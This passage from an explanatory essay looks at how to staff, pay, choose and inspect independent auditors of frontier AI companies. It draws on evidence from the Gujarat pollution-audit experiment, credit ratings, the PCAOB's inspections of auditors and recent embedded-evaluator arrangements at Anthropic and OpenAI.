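Inspectors also cited 1.51% more violations at a business for each extra violation at the one they had inspected just before. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, the published version of the study, estimates that inspectors would detect 11% more violations if managers could double such carry-over effects and remove the effects of the daily schedule. Managers might need little more than a better timetable to remove the schedule's effects, but it is less obvious how they could double the carry-over.

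A regulator could occasionally plant faults for AI auditors to find. This would measure how much they catch and, if they respond as food inspectors do, make them more alert. Nobody has shown that this works for AI audits, and auditors who came to expect planted faults might waste time looking for them.

### Hundreds of public auditors

Britain and the United States started their AI institutes with very different amounts of money. In 2023 Britain gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute. For the 2024 fiscal year, the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute that became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

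Stein, Gandhi and colleagues conclude in *Public vs Private Bodies* that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union could need hundreds of public AI auditors. They looked at nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, medical software and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, and scaled the public bodies' staff numbers to the size of the US advanced AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024.

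Stein and colleagues call this a rough first estimate and acknowledge that an industry's size may be a poor guide to how much auditing it needs. The estimate also assumes that public bodies would do the most sensitive work themselves, such as white-box tests for threats to national security. If private auditors did more of this work, they would have to hire some of the staff that the estimate assigns to governments.

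A bottom-up estimate also puts the number of auditors needed in the hundreds. Stein and colleagues think a demanding audit might need up to a dozen people for a single threat. Auditing five companies for four threats each would then take up to 240 people if the audits ran at the same time.

METR's experience suggests a lower number for narrower work. Its autumn assessment of Anthropic took about two and a half full-time people 11 weeks, or roughly 0.6 of a working year, and covered one area of risk at one company. Covering four areas at five companies three times a year would take 60 such assessments, or about 36 working years. METR has 35 employees, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report. So even this lighter programme would take the equivalent of METR's whole staff, leaving nobody to develop new tests.

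A bill in Massachusetts would require independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months, as well as yearly compliance audits, so three rounds of evaluation a year is a realistic workload to plan for. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the right skills to staff a system this demanding.

### Competing with AI companies for staff

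METR's founder, Beth Barnes, says a shortage of staff, rather than of money, limits the organisation. She would like a team many times larger and says METR can raise the funds for it. According to 金融界, METR advertises salaries of up to $503,000. METR's careers page describes base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs".

The $10 million that Congress allowed for the American institute would pay for about 20 people at METR's top salary of $503,000, with nothing left for computing. Two hundred people would cost about $100 million a year. Most auditors would earn less than that salary, but a government that offers ordinary public-sector pay will struggle to hire people whom AI companies also want.

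In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) summarised public comments on AI accountability in *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem*. Commenters already thought the workforce for evaluating AI was too small, and Anthropic wrote that "red teaming talent currently resides within private AI labs". (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) NTIA favoured federal support through education, research funding, prizes, datasets, computing power and hiring into government.

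Higher pay could attract experts within months, but at first it mostly moves them from one employer to another. If an auditor recruits someone from a developer's own safety team, the auditor may find more problems while the developer finds fewer, and the public could end up no safer. Training brings new people into the work but takes longer. The factory audits suggest that short courses in specific auditing skills might be a better investment than general degrees, though spotting a forged payroll is much easier to teach than investigating a frontier model.

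Not every auditor has to be an AI researcher. Someone who can follow an evidence trail can audit a company's release records, and a security specialist can audit its security. But Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team can't audit a development role that none of its members understands. If he is right, each team still needs some AI researchers, who are among the hardest people to find.

Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that designs standards for AI audits, told Irwin that continuous auditing is "a really intensive ask" but probably not an insurmountable one. Sara Jacobs, a member of the US Congress, is working on a bill under which the government would do some of the auditing itself until there are enough independent auditors. That would help only if the government could recruit faster than private auditors, which is doubtful because both want the same people.

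Governments can also buy work from existing auditors. METR, for example, gets a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk that humans lose control of AI. Such contracts could help an auditor grow, but as long as auditors can't find staff, a new contract may displace other work.

### How far automated agents lower the cost

If staff are scarce, AI agents could do part of the work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible, partly so that others can reproduce the results. AuditBench's agent carried out far more investigations than any human team could have attempted. Automation makes it affordable to test a model every night and so catch faults that appear and disappear between yearly audits.

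The percentage saved on a whole audit is smaller than the percentage saved on each test. Suppose an audit costs $500,000, of which 40% is spent running tests and grading the results. If AI agents cut that part by 90%, the audit still costs $320,000, because people have to read records, interview staff, argue with the company over its evidence and write the report.

False alarms could cancel out even this saving. At METR's top salary, an expert's working day costs a little over $2,000. If the agents flag 200 suspicious results and an expert needs half a day to check each one, that costs at least $200,000, more than the $180,000 that automation saved. The audit might still be better, because the agents could examine far more behaviour than people would, but it would need more of the experts who are hardest to hire.

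Agents also use computing power, which costs money. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses significant amounts of free access to their models. A public computing budget would let auditors run large tests without relying on companies for free access. This would be one of the easier things for a government to provide, since it doesn't depend on recruiting anyone.

A hundred runs of the same agent also differ from a hundred auditors because the runs share blind spots. Their combined detection rate therefore soon reaches a ceiling, as it did in the example where half of all failures were invisible. A regulator could vary the underlying models and tools, but models from different companies may have learned from similar data and miss similar failures.

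Developers can use the same agents before the auditors arrive. If they fix everything the agents find, the systems become safer, but the remaining failures are the ones agents are bad at finding. An external auditor who relied on the same agents would then have a lower detection rate than before, whatever the audit cost. To keep the rate up, auditors would have to spend what they save on methods the developer hasn't tried.

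## Who chooses and pays the auditor

More money for audits raises the detection rate only if auditors use it to look for failures and report the ones they find. Auditors have some reason to do neither when their clients can replace them.

### How an honest report can cost the auditor money

An auditor might make $100,000 a year in profit from one developer and expect to keep that client for another five years. If the auditor finds a broken safeguard and reporting it carries a 30% risk of losing the client, reporting has an expected cost of $150,000. Keeping quiet is also risky, because someone else may discover the failure and ask why the auditor missed it. If that has a 5% chance of happening and would cost the auditor $2 million in lost business, the expected cost of silence is $100,000, so the auditor does better by keeping quiet. If the chance of discovery were 10%, the expected cost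 of silence would be $200,000 and reporting would be cheaper.

Few auditors would do this sum, and fewer would suppress a serious finding outright. Calling the failure minor is easier, as is mentioning it to managers but leaving it out of the report. Skipping the test that might reveal the failure is easier still, and it saves money. A rule that made auditors publish everything they found wouldn't help in that case, because a skipped test produces no findings.

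Detection rates can fall even if every auditor is honest, because developers can choose lenient auditors. Suppose five auditors would find and report 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of a developer's failures. If a regulator assigned them at random, the average detection rate would be 40%. If every developer hired the most lenient one, it would be 20%. Some developers might prefer a strict auditor because its approval is worth more to customers and investors, but only if customers and investors can tell strict auditors from lenient ones.

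### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing who chooses and pays the auditor comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The experiment ran alongside the same team's test of extra pollution inspections.

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in the study's category hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent its report to the plant and the regulator. The written safeguards looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

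Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. So some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the ordinary one. The reform had four parts:

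1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced backchecks on a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

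Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of plants under the ordinary system, whose auditors didn't know this might happen. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), while the backchecks found that 59% did. The auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of plants, but only 19% of backcheck readings fell in that range. They also reported fewer very clean plants than the backchecks found. Auditors who were only protecting dirty clients would have had no reason to make clean ones look worse, so many were probably writing down a safe number instead of measuring.

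Across all the pollutants, auditors under the ordinary system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut these false reports by about 80%. The published estimates also allow a rough calculation of the detection rate for violations at the plants that colleges backchecked.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to backchecks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
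| Readings over the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Highest possible detection rate | 35% | 86% |

The last row is the second row divided by the first. Its figures are upper limits because some of the violations auditors reported may have been false alarms. Even so, few measures seem to have raised detection this much.

The auditors' skill had little to do with the fall in false reports. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at plants in the reformed system. The reform didn't improve coverage. In both groups, roughly 30% of plants submitted no audit in a given year, some because they had closed or said they were exempt. Adjusting for differences between plants that did and didn't submit audits reduced the estimated fall in false reports from 23 percentage points to 19.

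Plants under the reformed system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

### What the experiment leaves open

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as one package, so nobody knows how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant that could still choose who audited it would value an auditor's reputation for leniency, even with backchecks. Without backchecks, the plant could pay the auditor on the side for a good report. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

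Higher pay alone probably can't explain the result. The new fee was 21,000 rupees above the ordinary price, but taking all the measurements added about 26,000 to an auditor's costs, so the average auditor would have made more by skipping measurements and keeping the extra money. The researchers also found some evidence, though not from the random assignment, that paying auditors for accuracy improved reporting further in the second year. A government that copied only the central pool would be relying on a reform that nobody has tested.

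The auditors were also reporting simple quantities. The law sets a limit for a pollutant's concentration, and a second team can check the measurement by sampling the same pipe with the same equipment. An AI auditor may have to judge whether a company's argument for safety is sound, and two competent, unbiased teams can disagree about that.

This makes it harder to copy the practice of paying auditors for accuracy. If a government paid AI auditors for each failure they reported, the auditors would raise more false alarms. If it paid them for agreeing with a second team, they would tend to report what they expected that team to find and leave out unusual findings. Paying them to find planted faults would avoid both problems if the test included clean systems and penalised false alarms, but auditors might then concentrate on the kinds of fault that organisers tend to plant.

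The possible gain also depends on how often AI auditors report the failures they recognise. In the invented example from the start, where auditors already reported most of them, perfect reporting added only four percentage points. If they had reported 40% of them, perfect reporting would have raised the detection rate from 13% to 34%. Nobody has measured this reporting rate for AI auditors. A government could do so by having developers plant faults before ordinary commercial audits, without warning the auditors, and then comparing the auditors' working notes with their reports.

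### Customers who shop for leniency

Garages that test vehicle emissions have a similar conflict of interest, because drivers can go elsewhere if they expect to fail. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more local competitors passed a higher share of vehicles and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. This is a correlation, but the lost customers suggest why competition might make testers lenient.

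If a government licensed another 20 AI audit firms, it would ease the staff shortage but also give developers 20 more chances to find a lenient firm. Competition between firms is less of a danger if someone other than the developer chooses the auditor.

Credit ratings allow a more direct comparison of payment arrangements. The companies that issue bonds usually pay for the ratings, but some agencies charge investors instead. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia, who compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. If the agencies had differed only in their methods, the amount of business at stake shouldn't have mattered.

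The same conflict can exist inside a single firm. According to Duflo and colleagues, Griffin and Tang found that one rating agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the business-oriented team that produced the ratings. The gap between the two teams' accuracy predicted later downgrades.

### Amodei's embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's (Amodei, 2026). The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both finished models and the training process. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to this and called on governments to require it of other companies. Fortune reported the commitment in *Anthropic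 grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026).

When Anthropic announced in October that a METR team had begun work, it promised that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least once a quarter, and a clear procedure for escalating serious concerns. It suggests starting with how companies monitor their internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned.

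A right to publish protects an auditor who has already decided to report something, but it does less for one who worries about not being invited back. GovAI's quarterly schedule would help a little because people would notice a missing report, but an auditor could still submit a bland one without drawing attention.

*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum signed by more than 100 researchers and others in the field, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control. It says that no AI company should own or govern them, that they should have no other significant business with the companies they evaluate, and that no payment should depend on what they find. It also calls for several evaluation organisations inside each company, free to say where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff. Such disagreements would help a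 regulator spot a lenient evaluator by comparison with a strict one.

On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would also embed evaluators. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, while saying that pooled or government money would be better.

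Accenture is also a large customer of Anthropic. Stanciuc reports that it has the biggest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which probably counts as "other significant commercial business" under the open letter. Accenture is big enough to survive losing the evaluation contract, so it depends less on Anthropic than a small auditor would. But it also advises clients on adopting AI, and a damning report on Claude could make that consulting harder to sell.

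Other evaluators refuse money from the companies. The non-profit AVERI audited Google DeepMind without compensation, and MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes its policy of taking no cash from frontier AI companies or their executives. METR doesn't take the companies' money either. This removes one source of pressure, but the evaluator still needs the company to grant access. In Gujarat, the plants lost the power to pay or dismiss their auditors. No voluntary scheme at an AI company has removed both powers.

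### Would the companies capture their evaluators?

Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) expects embedded evaluators to become too close to the companies they watch. Amodei compared these evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He thinks that without that threat, the evaluators' relationship with the companies will look more like Arthur Andersen's with Enron.

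Karpf also argues that evaluators may hesitate to embarrass Anthropic if they hope to work there. He has seen the company advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators have the same skills as the Anthropic staff at the next desk but earn a fifth as much, sooner or later they will apply to join the company. Matching the salaries would weaken their motive to move, but Karpf points out that the money might come from funders who are deeply invested in Anthropic.

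METR advertises up to $503,000 for some jobs, so the salary gap there is probably smaller than he supposes. But shares in a fast-growing company can be worth far more than a salary, and Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. That rule removes a direct conflict of interest but makes a later move to Anthropic more tempting.

Capture can also be psychological. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. The Gujarat results are somewhat reassuring, since auditors there changed their reports when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent three days a year at each plant, while embedded evaluators may spend every working day with the company's staff.

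METR's record so far suggests that it is neither completely captured by AI companies nor completely independent of them. It publicly criticised Anthropic's August risk report, which a captured evaluator would have been unlikely to do, but it has also admitted holding back somewhat to protect its relationships with companies. Readers can't tell from a few published reports how many findings an evaluator softened or never pursued.

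*Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, supports the idea in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) but warns that it "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions. Apollo has a commercial interest in evaluators getting more access, resources and influence, but its warning is still sensible, because evaluators have little reason to spend months on an honest report if the company can ignore it.

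OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, voluntarily pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo and METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors and the planned investigations, but concludes that the agreements don't provide the employee-level access that Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, under which companies choose their own auditors, and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

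Amodei has since moved towards Karpf's position on compulsion. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. A law could stop a company from expelling its evaluators after a bad report. But if the law let the company choose them, the comparison with banking would still be misleading, because a bank doesn't choose its government supervisors.

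### Other ways to choose and pay

In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives. Lawmakers had usually made smaller changes. In 2008, for example, credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to collect payment up front. A company could then no longer withhold the fee because it disliked the rating, but the agency still had a reason to please the company to win its next contract.

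A government could charge every developer a compulsory levy and use the money to pay auditors. The levy could be small: 0.4% would raise $100 million a year, based on Stein and colleagues' figure for the size of the US industry, and 200 highly paid auditors might cost about that much. The main objection is that a levy changes only who pays the auditors. If developers still choose their auditors, the auditors still compete to please them.

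A voluntary pooled fund needs no new tax, so developers could set one up much sooner. But contributors can leave. If five companies contributed equally, any one of them could threaten to withdraw 20% of the budget after a harsh report. This danger would be smaller if companies committed their contributions several years in advance.

If a public body assigns auditors, companies no longer choose their own. Random assignment suited Gujarat, where 42 certified audit firms worked in the first year and could do much the same job. Frontier AI has only a handful of capable evaluators, and they specialise, so a random draw might send biologists to examine a company's computer security. Officials would instead have to match auditors to tasks, which requires expertise, and companies could lobby those officials. Developers would also object to admitting an auditor whose security they distrust.

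Letting the developer choose from a short list might answer that last objection, but it would lower the average detection rate. With the five auditors from the earlier example, whose detection rates run from 20% to 60%, random assignment gives an average of 40%. If the public body draws two names and the developer takes the more lenient one, the average falls to 30%. Free choice would give 20%, so the short list loses half of the gain from random assignment. A better rule would let the developer reject an auditor only for a stated security reason that the public body accepts.

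Insurers could also hire the auditors. An insurer loses money if an auditor misses a problem that leads to an accident it covers, so it has a reason to prefer a strict auditor. But its losses are limited to what the policy covers. If a policy pays at most $1 billion and an accident does $100 billion of damage, the insurer bears 1% of the harm, so it will spend less on prevention than the full damage would justify. Insurers also compete for customers, and one that hired a strict auditor might lose business to one that didn't. Insurers would have no obvious reason to publish what the auditor found.

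Cooling-off periods address the revolving door that worries Karpf. Evaluators could not take a job with a company for perhaps a year or two after auditing it. The main objection is that this could worsen the staff shortage, because many people would avoid an auditing job that closed off the best-paid alternative. A government could pay evaluators during the waiting period, as some employers do when they stop staff from joining a competitor, but at METR's top salary that would cost about $500,000 per person per year.

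A related idea is rotation, which requires a company to change auditors every few years. Three former chairmen of the US securities regulator supported it after the Enron scandal, but Congress didn't adopt it. Gujarat already had a three-year limit when auditors were falsifying 29% of readings. Plants could still choose another lenient auditor, and the limit made a reputation for leniency more valuable because auditors regularly needed new clients. Rotation would probably work better if a public body chose the replacement.

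A government that isn't ready to choose an AI company's evaluators itself could at least fix the length of their appointment. The company might choose them for a single three-year term, pay the whole fee into an account it doesn't control, and need a regulator's consent to dismiss them early. The company could still pick lenient evaluators, and they might still hope for a job there afterwards, but they would no longer risk losing their access or their fee each time they reported a failure.

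## Government inspection of the auditors themselves

A government can let companies choose and pay their auditors and still make lax auditing risky, by sending inspectors to check the auditors' work. Until the early 2000s, US audit firms checked one another. *Auditing the auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) explains that each firm picked its own reviewer and was more likely to pick a different one after a bad review. In December 2001 Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review, shortly before Andersen admitted shredding documents about Enron. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the PCAOB, whose inspectors the audit firms can't choose.

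### How the PCAOB inspects

A firm has to register with the PCAOB before it can audit a US-listed company. More than 1,600 firms worldwide have registered, according to the PCAOB's *Investor Bulletin* (2025). Registration gives the PCAOB most of its power, since a firm that loses its registration also loses its US-listed clients. Listed companies fund the PCAOB through compulsory fees in proportion to their market value, so an unhappy audit firm can't cut off the PCAOB's funding. But the SEC appoints the PCAOB's board and has to approve its budget.

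Every year, inspectors visit firms with more than 100 listed clients. They visit smaller firms at least once every three years. They choose most of the audits they review because they think the client's accounts are unusually likely to contain a serious error, and the rest at random (PCAOB, *Basics of Inspections*). The firm has no say in the choice. Inspectors review only parts of each audit, usually difficult ones such as checking whether the client recorded its revenue correctly. They read the auditors' working papers and interview the people who did the work.

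If the inspectors still see a problem after discussing it with the firm, they put it in writing and the firm can reply. The most serious findings concern audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The deficiency rate that newspapers report is the share of inspected audits with such a finding. The PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* lists other breaches separately, including breaches of independence rules.

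Inspectors also examine how the firm is run, such as how it promotes partners and whether it takes on risky clients. By law, the PCAOB keeps any criticisms of these practices secret for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems by then. In September 2026 the PCAOB (2026) released further parts of two older inspection reports because the problems they described hadn't been fixed in time. The delay gives firms a strong reason to fix problems, but it also keeps clients and investors from learning about them.

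An inspection finding carries no penalty in itself. For a penalty, inspectors have to refer the case to the PCAOB's enforcement division, which can seek fines, bans on individual auditors or the loss of the firm's registration. Penalties fell by about half in 2025, to $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The PCAOB completed 28 auditing cases that year before its chair, Erica Williams, left in July, and only five afterwards. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) attributes more than 98% of the year's penalties to the months before she left.

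### The board's troubles and the 2025 results

Williams's departure was part of a larger upheaval. In 2025 the US House passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget and staff (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be*, 2026). Demetrios Logothetis became chairman in February 2026.

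The deficiency rates published later that year were much lower than before. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives results from 780 audits at 143 firms.

| Type of audit firm | Deficiency rate, 2024 inspections | Deficiency rate, 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| The four largest US firms | 20% | 8% |
| US firms outside the global networks, inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
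| US firms outside the global networks, inspected every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Foreign firms outside the global networks | 76% | 58% |

For the four largest firms, the rate had risen from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 5% in 2025. The firm credits a $1 billion investment in technology and talent, according to Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026).

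CLS Blue Sky Blog is sceptical of the steep one-year fall in the four largest firms' rate. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14% to 17%, and the odds of such a steep fall by chance are about 1 in 14,000. The PCAOB also finished the four firms' reports up to nine weeks apart, whereas a year earlier all four had the same date. The post suggests that some firms may have persuaded the board or the SEC to delete findings, but says this is speculation because the law keeps the whole process secret.

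The breakdown by type of firm doesn't show whether US firms got better or inspectors became more lenient towards US firms in general. If the PCAOB had gone easy only on the most powerful firms, the small US ones shouldn't have improved by 21 percentage points. If it had gone easy on everyone, the rate for foreign members of the big networks should have fallen too, but it rose slightly. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors also found fault with 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025, which doesn't suggest leniency. Logothetis says the PCAOB is still working out what produced the results.

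### Why a deficiency rate is not a miss rate

Even if inspectors stayed just as strict, a fall in the deficiency rate from 20% to 8% wouldn't necessarily mean that auditors miss fewer misstatements. Suppose inspectors examine 100 audits and judge 20 deficient, and four of the 100 clients have misstated their accounts. The auditors may have caught all four misstatements, with the 20 deficient audits all at honest companies. Or they may have missed all four, in audits whose files looked thorough. The deficiency rate is 20% in both cases, but the miss rate is zero in the first and 100% in the second.

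PCAOB inspectors usually can't tell which case they are looking at. They have the auditor's files and whatever the company has published, but no direct access to the company's managers or books. If a company fooled its auditor with a forged contract, the inspector will probably find a copy of that contract in the file.

The audit industry uses the same gap to argue that deficiencies matter less than they seem to. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) states that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led to a restatement, a correction of the company's published accounts. The Center represents the inspected firms, so it has an interest in making deficiencies look harmless. Its 312 audits also appear to come only from the six largest firms (64 at each of the big four, 29 at BDO and 27 at Grant Thornton), and not to include all 780 that the PCAOB reviewed.

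By Ho and Flook's figures, inspectors judged about 39 of those 312 audits deficient, so at most one deficient audit in 39 led to a restatement. This suggests that most deficiencies don't conceal a known error. Auditors may still have missed more than one misstatement, because inspectors who can't open the company's books will seldom uncover an error that the auditor overlooked. One in 312 is therefore closer to a minimum for the share of audits that missed a misstatement.

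Inspections have sometimes exposed more. Lennox and Pittman cite research on 316 early inspection reports on small audit firms. Of these, 22 (7%) disclosed that the inspection had led a client to restate its accounts. This is a share of reports, each covering several audits, so it isn't comparable with the industry's figure.

The deficiency rate can rise even while auditors are getting better, so it isn't a reliable measure of how much they miss. In 2010, the PCAOB told its inspectors to concentrate on audits of companies' internal controls, after the standard changed in 2007 and adverse opinions then fell. According to DeFond and Lennox, the share of the four largest firms' inspected audits with control deficiencies rose from 3.8% to 32.7% between 2010 and 2013. Over the same years, these firms more than doubled the share of misstating clients they caught.

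### What auditors do after a critical inspection

It is harder to show that the inspections caused the improvement, because companies' controls and the economy were changing too. DeFond and Lennox dealt with this by using the fact that some firms received much harsher reports than others. Their method resembles a difference-in-differences design, which compares how two groups change over the same period. Suppose adverse opinions rise from 2% to 5% of clients at a firm that inspectors criticised harshly, and from 2% to 3% at one they criticised mildly. The estimated effect of the harsher criticism is

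(5 − 2) − (3 − 2) = 2 percentage points

The subtraction removes anything that affected both firms equally that year, as well as lasting differences between them, such as one firm having riskier clients. DeFond and Lennox applied this to 13,933 opinions on internal controls for the financial years 2010 to 2013. A client's chance of an adverse opinion was 2.0% after a mild inspection report, in which 2.7% of the inspected audits had control deficiencies, and 5.2% after a harsh one, in which 38.5% did. Criticism of other parts of the firm's audits made no significant difference to its opinions on controls, as one would expect if firms were fixing the specific problems inspectors had raised.

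Auditors might have started failing more clients to keep the inspectors happy. DeFond and Lennox therefore checked clients that had misstated their accounts and so deserved an adverse opinion. These companies did receive more adverse opinions after harsher inspection reports. The effect was clear for large audit firms but not statistically significant for firms inspected every three years, which had few clients in the sample. Nobody can be sure whether the extra adverse opinions at other companies were right, because a weak control doesn't always produce a misstatement. But adverse opinions didn't increase disproportionately at those companies.

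The large firms also charged more after a critical report, which suggests that they were doing more work. Firms that failed more clients before an inspection didn't get less critical reports, so auditors had little to gain from doing so.

Inspectors mostly criticised auditors for testing controls badly (17% of inspected audits). In 2%, they said that auditors had found a weakness but misjudged how serious it was. Both kinds of criticism led to more adverse opinions. Better testing mainly raises exposure, while better judgement raises recognition and perhaps reporting, so inspection seems to affect several factors in the detection rate.

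The improvement started from a very low level, though, and even in 2013 the four largest firms caught only 9% of their misstating clients.

### Auditors whom the inspectors couldn't reach

DeFond and Lennox could only compare harsh inspections with mild ones, because the PCAOB inspects every US firm that audits listed companies. The effect of having no inspections is easier to study in foreign firms. Many of them audit companies whose shares trade in New York, but some governments, including China's, long refused to let PCAOB inspectors in.

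Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect with those whose governments blocked inspection. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more control weaknesses. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs that managers had manipulated profits. The first two results measure how often auditors reported problems, so they could partly reflect extra caution. Caution alone wouldn't obviously have reduced the manipulation of profits.

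Governments that keep inspectors out may differ from others in ways that also affect auditing, such as how seriously their courts take fraud. But Lamoreaux's results are the more useful ones for a country with no inspector yet, because they bear on whether to inspect auditors at all.

China began letting PCAOB inspectors in in 2022. According to Cornerstone Research, the PCAOB completed 66 auditing cases against foreign firms, not only Chinese ones, between 2022 and 2025, more than half of all such cases in its history.

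### Clients who don't react and auditors who know when to try

Inspection might also work through the market, if companies dropped auditors with bad reports, but Lennox and Pittman found that audit firms with more weaknesses in their inspection reports didn't lose market share. Earlier research had found that under the old system, in which audit firms reviewed each other, firms with bad reviews lost clients and firms with clean ones gained them.

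Lennox and Pittman attribute this to omissions from the PCAOB's public reports, which give no overall rating and leave out criticisms of how the firm is run. Clients had used those parts of the old reviews. Lennox and Pittman conclude that the public now knows less about the quality of audit firms than before. Some clients may also not want to leave a lenient auditor, in which case fuller reports wouldn't help much.

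Auditors evidently respond to inspections even if their clients don't. In interviews that DeFond and Lennox cite, auditors said that a bad inspection hurts their pay and promotion prospects. The market's indifference therefore limits the ways inspection can work, but doesn't refute the finding that it works.

The timing of auditors' effort is a bigger worry. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, studied large audit firms' inspections of their own staff, which are separate from the PCAOB's. Audit teams can often predict which audits the firm will pick, and they work harder on those. The extra work makes a good rating more likely, and there is some evidence that it improves the client's accounts that year. The team returns to its old level of effort after a good rating but keeps working harder on that client's audits after a bad one.

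Predictable inspections therefore make an auditor's detection rate look higher than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm's teams detect 60% of misstatements when they expect an inspection and 40% when they don't, and that they expect inspections in a tenth of their audits. Judging by the inspected audits, the firm would seem to detect 60% of misstatements, but its average is 42%. The PCAOB selects some audits at random, which should reduce this problem, but it picks most by risk, and a team with a big, troubled client can probably guess that inspectors may come.

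Logothetis wants inspectors to use audit firms' own assessments to identify risky clients, which he says could let the PCAOB inspect more audits (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program*, 2026). Firms know their clients better than inspectors do, but once a firm learns that calling a client risky brings an inspection, it has a reason to call fewer clients risky.

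### The Boeing 737 MAX

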